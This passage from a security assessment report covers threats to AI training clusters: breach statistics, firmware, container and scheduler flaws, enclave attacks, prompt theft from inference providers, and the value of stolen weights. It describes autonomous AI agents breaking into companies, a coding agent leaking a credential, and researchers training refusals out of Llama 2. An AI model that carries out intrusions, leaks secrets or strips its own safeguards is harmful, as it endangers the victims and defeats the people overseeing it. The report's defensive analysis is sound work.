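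Customers are slow to correct these weaknesses. One of Verizon's partners tracked the cloud accounts of companies that supply others. The companies took about a month to fix half of the missing or faulty MFA settings, and only 23 per cent of them fixed all of theirs. They took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. In a separate set of organisations, 37 per cent had at least one administrator account without MFA on rented cloud infrastructure.

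The percentages in the table could change from year to year. A few prolific groups relied on voice phishing in 2025, and their campaigns probably account for much of the 23 per cent. Most of the underlying causes will last longer, because cloud services will still need logins and connections to one another.

### Which comparisons the figures allow

The cloud figures mostly cover customers' accounts, so they don't measure how often intruders break into Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's own systems. Storm-0558's use of a stolen Microsoft signing key was one such intrusion, but too few are public to calculate percentages. A laboratory that rents a cluster can use the cloud column as a guide to attacks on its own accounts and staff, but it needs other evidence about the operator.

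The table also doesn't show how often break-ins happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders enter 100 of every 1,000 cloud accounts in a year but only 10 of every 1,000 company networks. If they exploited flaws to get into 6 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second, that would be 6 break-ins per 1,000 cloud accounts and about 3 per 1,000 company networks. Cloud accounts would have about twice the rate of break-ins through flaws, despite the much smaller percentage. Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns against treating shares of breaches as probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48 per cent of the breaches, but this doesn't mean that an organisation has a 48 per cent chance of suffering it.

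Comparing how often intruders get into homes, offices, cloud accounts and data centres would require knowing how many of each are at risk and how many were entered. No public dataset has both numbers. Verizon's breach data exclude attacks on individuals unless an organisation is also harmed, so they include almost nothing on households. Breach statistics therefore can't show whether large data centres are harder to enter than offices. The argument that they are is based on their defences and on tests of those defences.

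The two reports count third-party breaches differently. Verizon finds third parties involved in 48 per cent of breaches, while Mandiant gives third-party compromise as the way in for 5 per cent of its cases. Verizon's figure includes breaches in which the only third party was the maker of flawed software. Mandiant counts only cases in which the attacker first broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another.

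### How long intruders stay

Dwell time, the period between an intrusion and its discovery, had a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The overall figure is low partly because extortionists want their victims to know about them. In 14 per cent of cases the attacker told the victim, typically with a ransom note, and the median for those cases was seven days. A spy who copies model weights would try to stay hidden, so an assessor should plan around the espionage figure of about four months, which may be long enough for an intruder to wait for a training run to finish.

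The most careful groups may stay hidden for longer than 122 days. Mandiant investigated a suspected Chinese espionage group that installed a hidden program called Brickstorm on network appliances, which cannot run ordinary monitoring software. The group then used genuine logins to reach the software that manages a company's virtual machines. It copied whole machines, including some that held stores of passwords, and read the copies without switching them on, so security software on the original machines had no suspicious activity to detect. Intrusions involving Brickstorm lasted an average of 393 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90.

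Because the early logs are gone, investigators often cannot tell how the group first got in. Mandiant calculates its statistics on entry routes only from cases with an identified route, so the table above probably under-represents long espionage operations. Those operations most resemble the attacks a frontier laboratory fears.

Insiders can remain undetected for a long time. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers, who got jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. Their median time before detection was 122 days, and several lasted more than a year. Other attackers bribed employees or contractors for their logins, and patching software would not have stopped either group.

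Some criminal groups specialise in gaining a first foothold, for instance through malicious advertisements, and then pass it to a partner who carries out the serious attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before the partner had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the partner's tools during the original infection. If a security team leaves a minor infection on a researcher's laptop until the next morning, a more capable group may have had access all night.

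### The exposure window

When attackers exploit a flaw, the danger lasts from their first use of it until the victim has fixed every affected machine. Combining the two reports gives a rough idea of how long that is.

Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting software vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the software's maker released a fix. In 2018, the average was 63 days after the fix.

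To measure how quickly organisations fix flaws, Verizon uses a list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Scans of more than 13,000 organisations showed that they had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. They had done nothing about 16 per cent and had fixed the rest on only some machines. For the flaws they fully fixed, the median time from detection to completion was 43 days.

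Take a flaw for which the maker releases a fix on day 0, and suppose that the company's scanner finds the flaw the same day. Attackers start on day −7, and the company repairs its last affected machine on day 43:

43 − (−7) = 50 days of exposure.

If the company patched everything in one day, the window would shrink to eight days. Faster patching can remove most of the exposure but not the first week, when there is no fix to install. During that week the company depends on measures that work against unknown flaws, such as isolation between systems, narrow permissions and good monitoring.

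The result is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different samples. Mandiant's is a mean for flaws that attackers exploited, timed from the first attack anywhere in the world, while Verizon's is a median for organisations that may never have been attacked through the flaws they were fixing. Most of those organisations would not be among the first victims on day −7. For many companies the danger grows once a fix is out, when more attackers know about the flaw. Investigators at Google, for example, linked at least four groups to attacks on a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before the fix, and six more to attacks after it.

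*Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a shorter median of nine days from detection to repair, using records from Qualys, one of Verizon's data partners. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while the 43 days run until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. A typical machine in the example would be exposed for 16 days and the slowest for about 50. An intruder needs only one machine, so the longer figure is the better guide for a cluster with thousands of servers.

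Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* treats the minus seven days as evidence that companies can no longer expect to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. The records do suggest a limit on how fast companies can patch. In each of the four years studied, organisations closed only 30 to 40 per cent of the catalogued flaws in the first week after detection, while the number of records rose from 69 million to 527 million. But when Verizon examined the catalogued flaws that attackers were exploiting almost every day, it found that 80 per cent dated from before 2024. An organisation that had kept up with its patches over the previous two years would have been safe from those older flaws, but some of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested had not kept up.

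### AI-run intrusions

The breach reports describe 2025, when attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar work. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon reached a similar view from records supplied by Anthropic, which had taken action against 793 users for malicious hacking-related activity. The typical user had sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Under 2.5 per cent of the techniques observed were rare, meaning that at most one known malicious program already existed for them. The records cover only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its own models, so they could miss more careful attackers.

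Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data showing a rise in exploited flaws were collected before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Slow patching is therefore a more likely explanation than AI for that year's rise.

By late 2026 AI tools were running large parts of some intrusions. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, describes an attacker who stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and tokens from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank. The attacker watched public records for newly registered web servers, chose those running Node.js, a common system for web programs, and broke in through a flaw called React2Shell. Automated scripts then searched each server, and other machines on the same network, for logins to cloud services, code repositories and AI services. The attacker's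 system tested which logins still worked and sorted them. The security firm CloudSEK identified six AI tools in the operation, each with its own role.

React's developers had disclosed the flaw in December 2025, almost a year before these reports, so the campaign depended on servers whose owners had not updated them. AI let the attacker work through hundreds of victims quickly, and the recovered logs covered only ten days. The campaign also shows why software flaws and stolen credentials are hard to treat as separate ways in. The attacker used the flaw to collect credentials, and any later intrusion using them would look to the victim like an ordinary login.

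An AI agent made a more focused attack on the AI company Perplexity in late October and early November. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent ran almost entirely on its own. It was looking for AWS credentials that would let its operator use two of the latest frontier models at someone else's expense. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It spread the search across more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 intermediate addresses, including household connections, so that no single account showed the search's full extent.

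The agent tried and failed to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching data from an internal address that provides cloud credentials. It disguised the address in several ways, but Perplexity's software checked the true destination at the moment of each connection and refused every time. Investigators also found a server with the attacker's working files, and related attacks had obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. An automated attacker can keep trying after many failures because each new attempt takes little effort.

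In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Assessors now have to consider AI systems as possible intruders, as well as the criminals and states that use them.

### AI-assisted defence

Defenders have the same technology. Perplexity's agent platform, Computer, was the first to flag the attack, on 2 November, some days after the attacker created the first accounts. This is encouraging, though the information comes from Perplexity, which sells the product. It was also a conventional control, the check on each connection's destination, that kept the attacker out. The AI system helped the company see that scattered requests belonged to one campaign.

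AI can also find flaws before attackers do. If a software maker finds a flaw in its own program and releases a fix before anyone has exploited it, attackers no longer have the week before day 0 in which to use it. This would help most against zero-days, which faster patching cannot prevent.

However, someone has to install a fix for every flaw that AI finds. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's announcement of its report, advises security teams to prepare for an influx of patches. Many were already falling behind. The median organisation had 16 of the catalogued flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, and the median repair took 11 days longer.

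Attackers also use AI to exploit published flaws, so the benefit of AI-assisted defence probably depends on how quickly an operator can install fixes. Finding more flaws could make an operator with automatic updates safer but leave the slower neoclouds with more published flaws they haven't yet fixed.

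## Weak points in the machinery of an AI cluster

Automatic updates protect a cluster only if its operator knows about every component that runs software, and a security team can respond only to activity it can see. Both conditions are harder to meet in a training cluster than in an office.

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre where a single owner trains frontier models. Its main finding was that none of these standards was designed for AI training. Many of their controls are still the foundation of good security, but they were designed for networks where defenders can inspect traffic and isolate a suspicious machine, and they do not define checkpoints or training runs as critical assets. A data centre with one owner and one purpose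 is the simplest case, and sharing the machines with other customers or a public service would add further gaps.

### Why office habits fail

An office security team usually places firewalls between departments and monitors the traffic passing through them. A training cluster has few places to put firewalls. Its network cards use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write to a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's operating system, so monitoring software running there does not detect the transfer. The links between accelerators have no inspection points.

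There is also too much traffic to inspect. Nvidia advertises 130 terabytes a second for the NVLink connections in one rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. That is 1,040 terabits a second, so checking a single rack would take more than a thousand inspection devices that each read a terabit a second. Any delay they added would slow the whole job, because the accelerators wait for one another at every step.

Defenders can still record which machines communicate and how much they send, without reading the contents. Training traffic is very regular, so an unusual connection might stand out more than it would on an office network. The management network carries far less data, so ordinary inspection remains practical there.

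Responding to an alarm is expensive too. If an office disconnects a suspicious laptop, one employee loses an afternoon. Suppose a run uses 100,000 accelerators that would each rent for $2 an hour. Halting it for a day to investigate wastes:

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million.

At that price, a security engineer who gets an ambiguous alarm at night will be tempted to wait. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends writing response plans in advance for stolen weights, altered checkpoints and manipulated training data. An assessor should ask who has the authority to stop a run and when that person last practised doing it.

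### Management controllers and firmware

Server makers often buy the software for their baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from a specialist. One of the largest is AMI, which makes MegaRAC. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) that let anyone who could reach a controller over the network take charge of it without a valid login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The affected machines included an HPE server that holds eight Nvidia GPUs for AI work. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited, the first BMC flaw to appear there. CISA did not identify the attackers or their victims, so the listing does not show that AI clusters were attacked.

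Guo and Tomlinson warn that an intruder who controls a BMC may be able to move from it into the server's main system, where the training program runs. Another target is the UEFI, the start-up code that prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. Malicious code there can remain even after the hard drive is replaced. If all the BMCs in a cluster accept the same password, the intruder can repeat the attack on thousands of servers.

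AMI released a fix the same month the flaw was disclosed, but server makers had to build it into their own firmware before operators could install it, and installing it takes servers out of use. A separate management network that neither the internet nor the training jobs can reach protects against both this flaw and undiscovered ones.

A further danger is that a previous customer may have altered a rented server's firmware. Laboratories that rent whole servers from a neocloud, without the provider's software, get more control over the machines, as did earlier customers. In 2019 Eclypsium rented such a server from IBM, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and returned it. When its researchers rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM then began reinstalling the firmware between customers. A root of trust like Google's Titan should catch altered start-up code, but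 a customer has to find out which components it checks.

An assessor should ask for the firmware version on every board and compare it with the maker's latest release. The assessor should also watch someone try to contact a BMC from an ordinary server in the cluster, because a diagram of a separate network does not prove that the separation works. For rented machines, the provider should be able to produce a record showing that it reinstalled and checked the firmware before handing them over.

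If a supplier is slow to fix its firmware, a laboratory can do little about it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that only a few companies make the main components of AI clusters, which leaves buyers with less bargaining power than they have when buying ordinary servers.

### Containers and the software inside them

A flaw that lets a program escape from its container can expose everything else on the server. A container also needs outside software to connect it to a GPU. On Nvidia hardware, this software is the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which has extensive privileges on the server while it makes the connection.

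In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take full control of the server. On a shared machine, the attacker could have read or altered other customers' data and models. Wiz demonstrated the flaw but reported no thefts that used it, and Nvidia issued a fix. Operators who ran each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine also had a second barrier, which stopped SemiAnalysis's testers at several neoclouds.

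Flaws that let a program escape its container matter even to a laboratory that has a cluster to itself. The laboratory uses containers to keep its researchers' jobs apart, and a thief with one junior researcher's login could use an escape to reach projects that the researcher was not allowed to see.

An attacker first has to get a malicious program into a container, and AI developers' reliance on shared code provides ways to do it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, the framework many laboratories use to write their training programs. The attacker uploaded a package to a public index under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a genuine component of PyTorch's test version. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy. The false package collected usernames,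 files from the user's home directory and environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys.

Model files can carry malicious programs as well. Some common formats store instructions along with the numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. Investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and Smith and Ingram report that others were still appearing a year later. Keras, another AI framework, introduced a safe loading mode, but an attacker could get round it by supplying a model file in an earlier version's format, which made Keras load older, vulnerable code.

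Laboratories can reduce these risks by installing only packages they have checked and signed, and by opening outside models on isolated machines first. An assessor can pick a running job and ask where each package in it came from. They can also check the version of the container toolkit on each server as a quick test of how well the operator keeps up with updates.

### Schedulers without a lock

A scheduler runs other people's programs, so an intruder who can submit jobs can run code without exploiting a software flaw. Ray, a popular open-source system, spreads a program over many machines. Anyscale, the company behind it, designed Ray for use inside a trusted network and shipped it without a login. Many users then connected it to the internet.

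In March 2024 Oligo Security described a campaign against open Ray servers, which it named ShadowRay and said had begun by September 2023. The attackers used the victims' accelerators to mine cryptocurrency and also took database passwords and access tokens for other services. Anyscale disputed that Ray had a vulnerability, because it had told users to restrict access themselves, but many had not done so. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which hijacked clusters searched for and infected others. It also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet. Most are unlikely to belong to frontier laboratories, but ordinary criminals looking for free computing had reached machines from which a more ambitious thief could have copied models and training data.

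Users of other AI software make the same mistake. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet, only 2 per cent of which required a login at the web connection. Mysterium sells privacy software, and some of the other services may have had other protection behind the first page. Even so, the count suggests that many operators rely on nobody finding their servers.

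In late 2025 Anyscale added an access-token check to Ray that operators could switch on. The scheduler must be hidden from the internet, but that is not enough, because an intruder with any foothold inside the network could still submit jobs. An assessor should therefore ask to see someone try to submit a job from outside the building and from an ordinary employee's laptop, and ask for a list of the accounts that may start one. The same tests apply to Slurm and Kubernetes, which schedule jobs in many clusters.

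### Faults in accelerator memory

When a job finishes on a GPU, its data can remain in memory until something overwrites it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next customer may be able to read what is left. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated a similar leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Its researchers reconstructed a chatbot's answers from data the chatbot's program had left behind. Nvidia's GPUs did not have that flaw.

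Rowhammer is a way of changing data in memory. Memory chips store bits as tiny electrical charges in rows, and a program that reads one row enough times can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers first described the effect in 2014. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* explains a 2025 version from ETH Zurich that targets DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. It worked on all 15 modules the researchers tested, and they used it to steal an encryption key and gain administrator rights.

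In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that Rowhammer also works on a GPU, Nvidia's A6000 workstation model. They reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit. Error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs single flipped bits, stopped the attack but slowed the GPU somewhat. The team saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory, so the result does not show that an attacker could do the same in a frontier training cluster.

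Both techniques generally require the attacker to run programs on the same accelerator as the victim, so they matter most where providers divide accelerators among customers, and much less where one laboratory has all the machines to itself. An assessor of a shared service should ask how the provider clears memory between jobs and whether error correction is on. Error counts are also worth checking. Natural faults produce a steady background of errors, but a sudden cluster of corrected errors on one machine is worth investigating, whatever the cause.

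### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing, which Microsoft uses to protect its signing services, keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, and the server's operator never holds the keys. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

A remote customer also needs proof that an enclave is genuine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the process for providing it, called attestation. The hardware computes a kind of fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the checks succeed. For a laboratory that rents machines from a neocloud, this is meant to keep the weights from the neocloud's own administrators.

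Accelerators gained these protections only recently. On Nvidia's H100, confidential mode encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it leaves the GPU's memory and NVLink traffic unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that customers using Blackwell can verify the state of the processor and the GPUs, but still cannot verify the program that manages the internal network's NVLink switches or the routes that it sets. The operator controls both. The paper studies groups of one to eight GPUs serving a model, whereas a frontier training run uses many thousands. On the older Hopper chips, confidential mode hardly slowed heavy arithmetic but did slow jobs that moved a lot of data. Training moves data constantly, so confidential mode could slow it more than serving. Good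 results from serving are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory could protect a whole training run this way.

### A flaw inside the enclave

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. In November 2026 an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models running inside enclaves. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users and the data of 18 AI agents that ran outside the enclaves.

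*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces the break-in to two errors. The first involved an SGLang function for updating a model's weights, which could run code contained in the data it received, the same danger as a malicious model file. SGLang's developers expected operators to protect the function with an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had not set one. The second was a flaw in NEAR AI's own software that let outside requests reach the function.

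The enclave's hardware worked as intended throughout. NEAR AI had published its code and settings, and volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but they did not find the rest of the path. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software under these services, in 2025, and of no provider that pays outsiders for finding flaws in it. Publishing code allows others to inspect it, but someone still has to do so, and the company has to act on the results.

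Another weakness is in the connection to the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can let a customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The attack works because the customer checks what software a machine runs but not which machine it is or where it is. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation proof to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included the one that Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp.

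### Attacks on enclaves by people in the building

Confidential computing is supposed to work even if the customer distrusts the operator, so it should withstand a dishonest technician. Three recent demonstrations show that it sometimes fails. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Made public | Server memory | What the interposer does |
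|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4, the older type | Redirects memory addresses |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5, the current type | Listens to encrypted traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Blocks some new data from being stored |

Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech carried out the TEE.fail attack with equipment they built for under $1,000. SecurityWeek reports that they extracted secret keys from both Intel and AMD enclaves. Some were attestation keys, which an attacker can use to forge the manufacturer's signature and to undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among those affected.

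DDRop works because Intel's and AMD's enclaves don't check that data read from memory is the latest version. The companies left out this check so that they could protect the large memories of cloud servers at reasonable speed. If the interposer prevents the memory from storing a new value, the processor reads the old one and accepts it, because it still decrypts correctly. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google used this to read the memory of a protected virtual machine on an Intel server, though they showed this only under the default setting of Intel's system. They also replaced the measurement that a virtual machine presents to customers, so that one under an attacker's control could pass as trustworthy.

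DDRop's board costs less than $200, and the team said it would publish the design and the code. But the attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to the machine, so an attacker's budget is a poor guide to whether they could do it. A technician with a badge and a stolen administrator's login might succeed where an outside criminal gang with $1 million failed. In its description of Battering RAM, KU Leuven (2025) names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

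AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no remedy for TEE.fail, because it never designed its enclaves to resist physical attacks. Buyers who expect an enclave to protect them against the operator's own staff may not have read about this limit. The three demonstrations show that an enclave needs guards, cameras and records of who opened which server, although none of them was a theft from a working data centre. An assessor should ask for those records, and for proof that the laboratory's software refuses to send data when attestation fails.

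### The theft of prompts in 2026

Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested enclaves and privacy settings by sending about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and login credentials that appeared nowhere else, including AWS keys for an empty account. If anyone used a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

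*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three inference providers, companies that run models for others, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest intrusion began in mid-July. In the largest, the thief took every test prompt that the researchers sent during several short periods in late October, a couple of hundred in all. Some came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so the thief was probably copying traffic where it entered the system. Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves also copied real customers' prompts, which passed through the same systems.

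The thieves tried some keys within hours, searched the AWS account for stored files and secrets, and attempted to create new users so they could return. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once.

Some of the stolen prompts were labelled Zero Data Retention, which meant the provider had promised not to store them after answering. HD Moore, who leads research at Dragos, wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The label could not stop a thief from copying requests as they arrived.

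Many of the test prompts had passed through OpenRouter, a service that distributes customers' requests among providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that it dropped three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 of the entry points that providers offer for particular models, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named the dropped providers by 1 December. They may not be the same three that the attackers entered.

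Phala, a provider that runs models only inside enclaves, has published its own account. Miller writes that the enclave should have prevented this theft, but Phala was running the breached server in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. An open-source developer had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software in this mode.

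Together AI lost prompts through a simpler mistake. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI agents put a credential into a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts that Together had collected for testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and an intruder downloaded them. The prompts included five of Dragos's planted credentials. Together pays outsiders to report flaws, so it was not ignoring security. A fourth host, Fireworks AI, had a separate breach that exposed some conversations with the AI assistant of the software company Notion. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes it as Fireworks's second breach.

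Dragos also found prompts leaking without any break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for AI computing offered very low prices and recorded what customers sent. An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as private. American companies hosting the laboratory's models passed some prompts back to it.

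The thieves in these cases stole prompts rather than model weights, and their victims were companies that serve models, many of which are public anyway. But serving companies and training clusters often use the same kinds of dashboards, credentials and proxies, and the intruders got in through those without attacking an accelerator. The research method is also useful to assessors, because a laboratory can plant false credentials in its own storage, code and chat systems, where no honest user has a reason to try them. These don't prevent theft, but they could expose an intruder who would otherwise go unnoticed for months.

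### Side channels

A side channel is a physical or timing effect from which an observer can infer a secret. The power a chip draws and the faint radio waves it gives off vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Someone who measures these changes many times while the chip uses an encryption key may be able to calculate the key without breaking the encryption.

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on ordinary processors for decades. An attacker does not always need to be near the machine. In 2020, the PLATYPUS attack recovered keys from an enclave using the power meter built into Intel processors, which any program on some systems could read. Intel then restricted access to the meter.

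Side-channel attacks on AI accelerators are mostly a suspected danger. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them, and adds that manufacturers' secret designs make this hard for independent researchers to check. A lack of published attacks on the latest accelerators is therefore weak evidence that they are secure. An attacker would probably target an encryption key rather than the model itself, because side channels leak information slowly and a frontier model's weights fill terabytes. A single key might be enough to steal the model if it decrypts a stored checkpoint.

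Governments protect classified computers with shielding, filtered power lines and a guarded zone around the room. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that data-centre standards outside classified settings rarely recommend enough of these protections. Shielding a site that draws a gigawatt would be expensive, and a laboratory worried mainly about criminals has better uses for the money. Shielding matters more for a cluster that a foreign intelligence service might target for years, particularly in a colocation building where strangers can rent the next room.

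Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) collect detailed records of power draw and temperature. These readings are probably too coarse to reveal a key, but they could show when a run starts, stops or fails. As a simple precaution, an assessor should ask who can read them, and whether other customers share the processors that handle the laboratory's keys or the power supply to those processors.

### Hardware tampered with before it arrives

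A saboteur or spy who cannot enter the building might alter equipment on its way there. IAPS warns that this threatens cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers. It considers components made in China especially risky but does not treat those from other countries as safe. Guo and Tomlinson add that the rush for AI hardware has shortened development times and concentrated supply among a few suppliers.

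Intelligence agencies have used this method. A US National Security Agency document from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden, describes agents intercepting network equipment in the post, installing hidden devices and sending the packages on to their targets. In a better-known but unproven case, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Neither case involved an AI training cluster. As with side channels, the lack of reported attacks on clusters is weak evidence that none has happened, because a good implant would be very hard to find.

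Inspection helps less than one might expect. Suppose someone has altered 10 of the 10,000 servers in a delivery, and the buyer opens 100 at random. The chance of choosing at least one altered server is about:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

To raise the chance of finding an altered server to 90 per cent, the buyer would have to open about 2,060 servers and recognise the implant every time. A spy may need only one altered server, so random inspections can discourage large-scale tampering but not a small, targeted operation.

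Buyers can do more by controlling how hardware reaches them. They can keep the final customer's name off orders, use sealed shipments, and compare each board's parts and firmware with a trusted example. A root of trust detects changed firmware, but not a device that only listens to a wire. Encryption between components reduces the data such a device could capture. An assessor should pick a few installed servers and ask for their history from the factory to the rack, including every company that stored or repaired them. Gaps in that history show how much opportunity there was for tampering, though they are not evidence that it happened.

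## What a thief could take, and what has been taken so far

How much a weak point matters depends on what an intruder can reach through it. A thief who takes over a monitoring dashboard may get some customers' prompts, while one who takes over the storage system may get the model.

The table compares six things a thief could take from a cluster or its users. The sizes are typical figures, and the ratings are rough judgements because stolen frontier models have no market price.

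| Asset | Size | Cost to create | Ease of hiding the theft | Use to a criminal | Use to a rival company | Use to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | A terabyte or more | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Moderate: a large transfer, but nothing goes missing | Extortion, resale, help with hacking | High, but legally risky to use openly | High: private use without safeguards |
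| Checkpoints | Up to several times the weights | The cost of the run so far | Moderate: copying is routine | As for weights, if late in the run | High: can continue the training | High: access before release |
| Algorithmic insights | One sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Years of research | Very easy for small ones | Low without a buyer | Very high | Very high, with chips and engineers |
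| Training data | Tens of terabytes of text, more with video | Low for web pages, high for experts' work | Hard for the whole, easy for the best parts | Extortion, personal details | High for experts' work | Moderate |
| Users' data | Kilobytes per conversation | Little for the operator | Easy in small amounts | High: passwords, blackmail | Customers' trade secrets | High: espionage |
| Computing time | Nothing to carry | The rent of the accelerators | Hard for long on a busy cluster | High: quick money | Low | Low, unless it lacks chips |

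A full checkpoint is larger than the finished weights because it also contains the training program's records of how it has been adjusting each weight. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need those records.

### Why weights are unusual loot

A thief needs only suitable computers to use a stolen model, whereas someone who steals the plans of a jet engine still needs a factory, special alloys and years of practice. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI threats, notes that someone who has the weights can in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

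An example shows how small that fraction can be. Developers of closed models rarely publish the size of their files, but some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download. The weights of one of these, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Suppose that a laboratory spent $500 million, in line with IAPS's figure for frontier models, on one the size of Kimi K3:

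$500 million ÷ 1,500 gigabytes ≈ $333,000 per gigabyte.

The whole file would fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. To run it, the thief could use a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them. If each accelerator rents for $5 an hour, a year's use costs:

8 × $5 × 24 × 365 ≈ $350,000.

This is less than 0.1 per cent of the assumed development cost. One server would be enough for a small team of hackers or analysts, though a company with millions of customers would need thousands.

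Removing the safeguards can be cheap as well. The developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so the thief leaves them behind, and the model's refusals can be trained away. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes researchers who removed the refusals from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 using one GPU, rented for about $200. They used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the model kept its general abilities. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far smaller than today's frontier models. Retraining a frontier model this way would take more hardware, but probably still very little compared with the original training run.

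### Why insights may be worth as much

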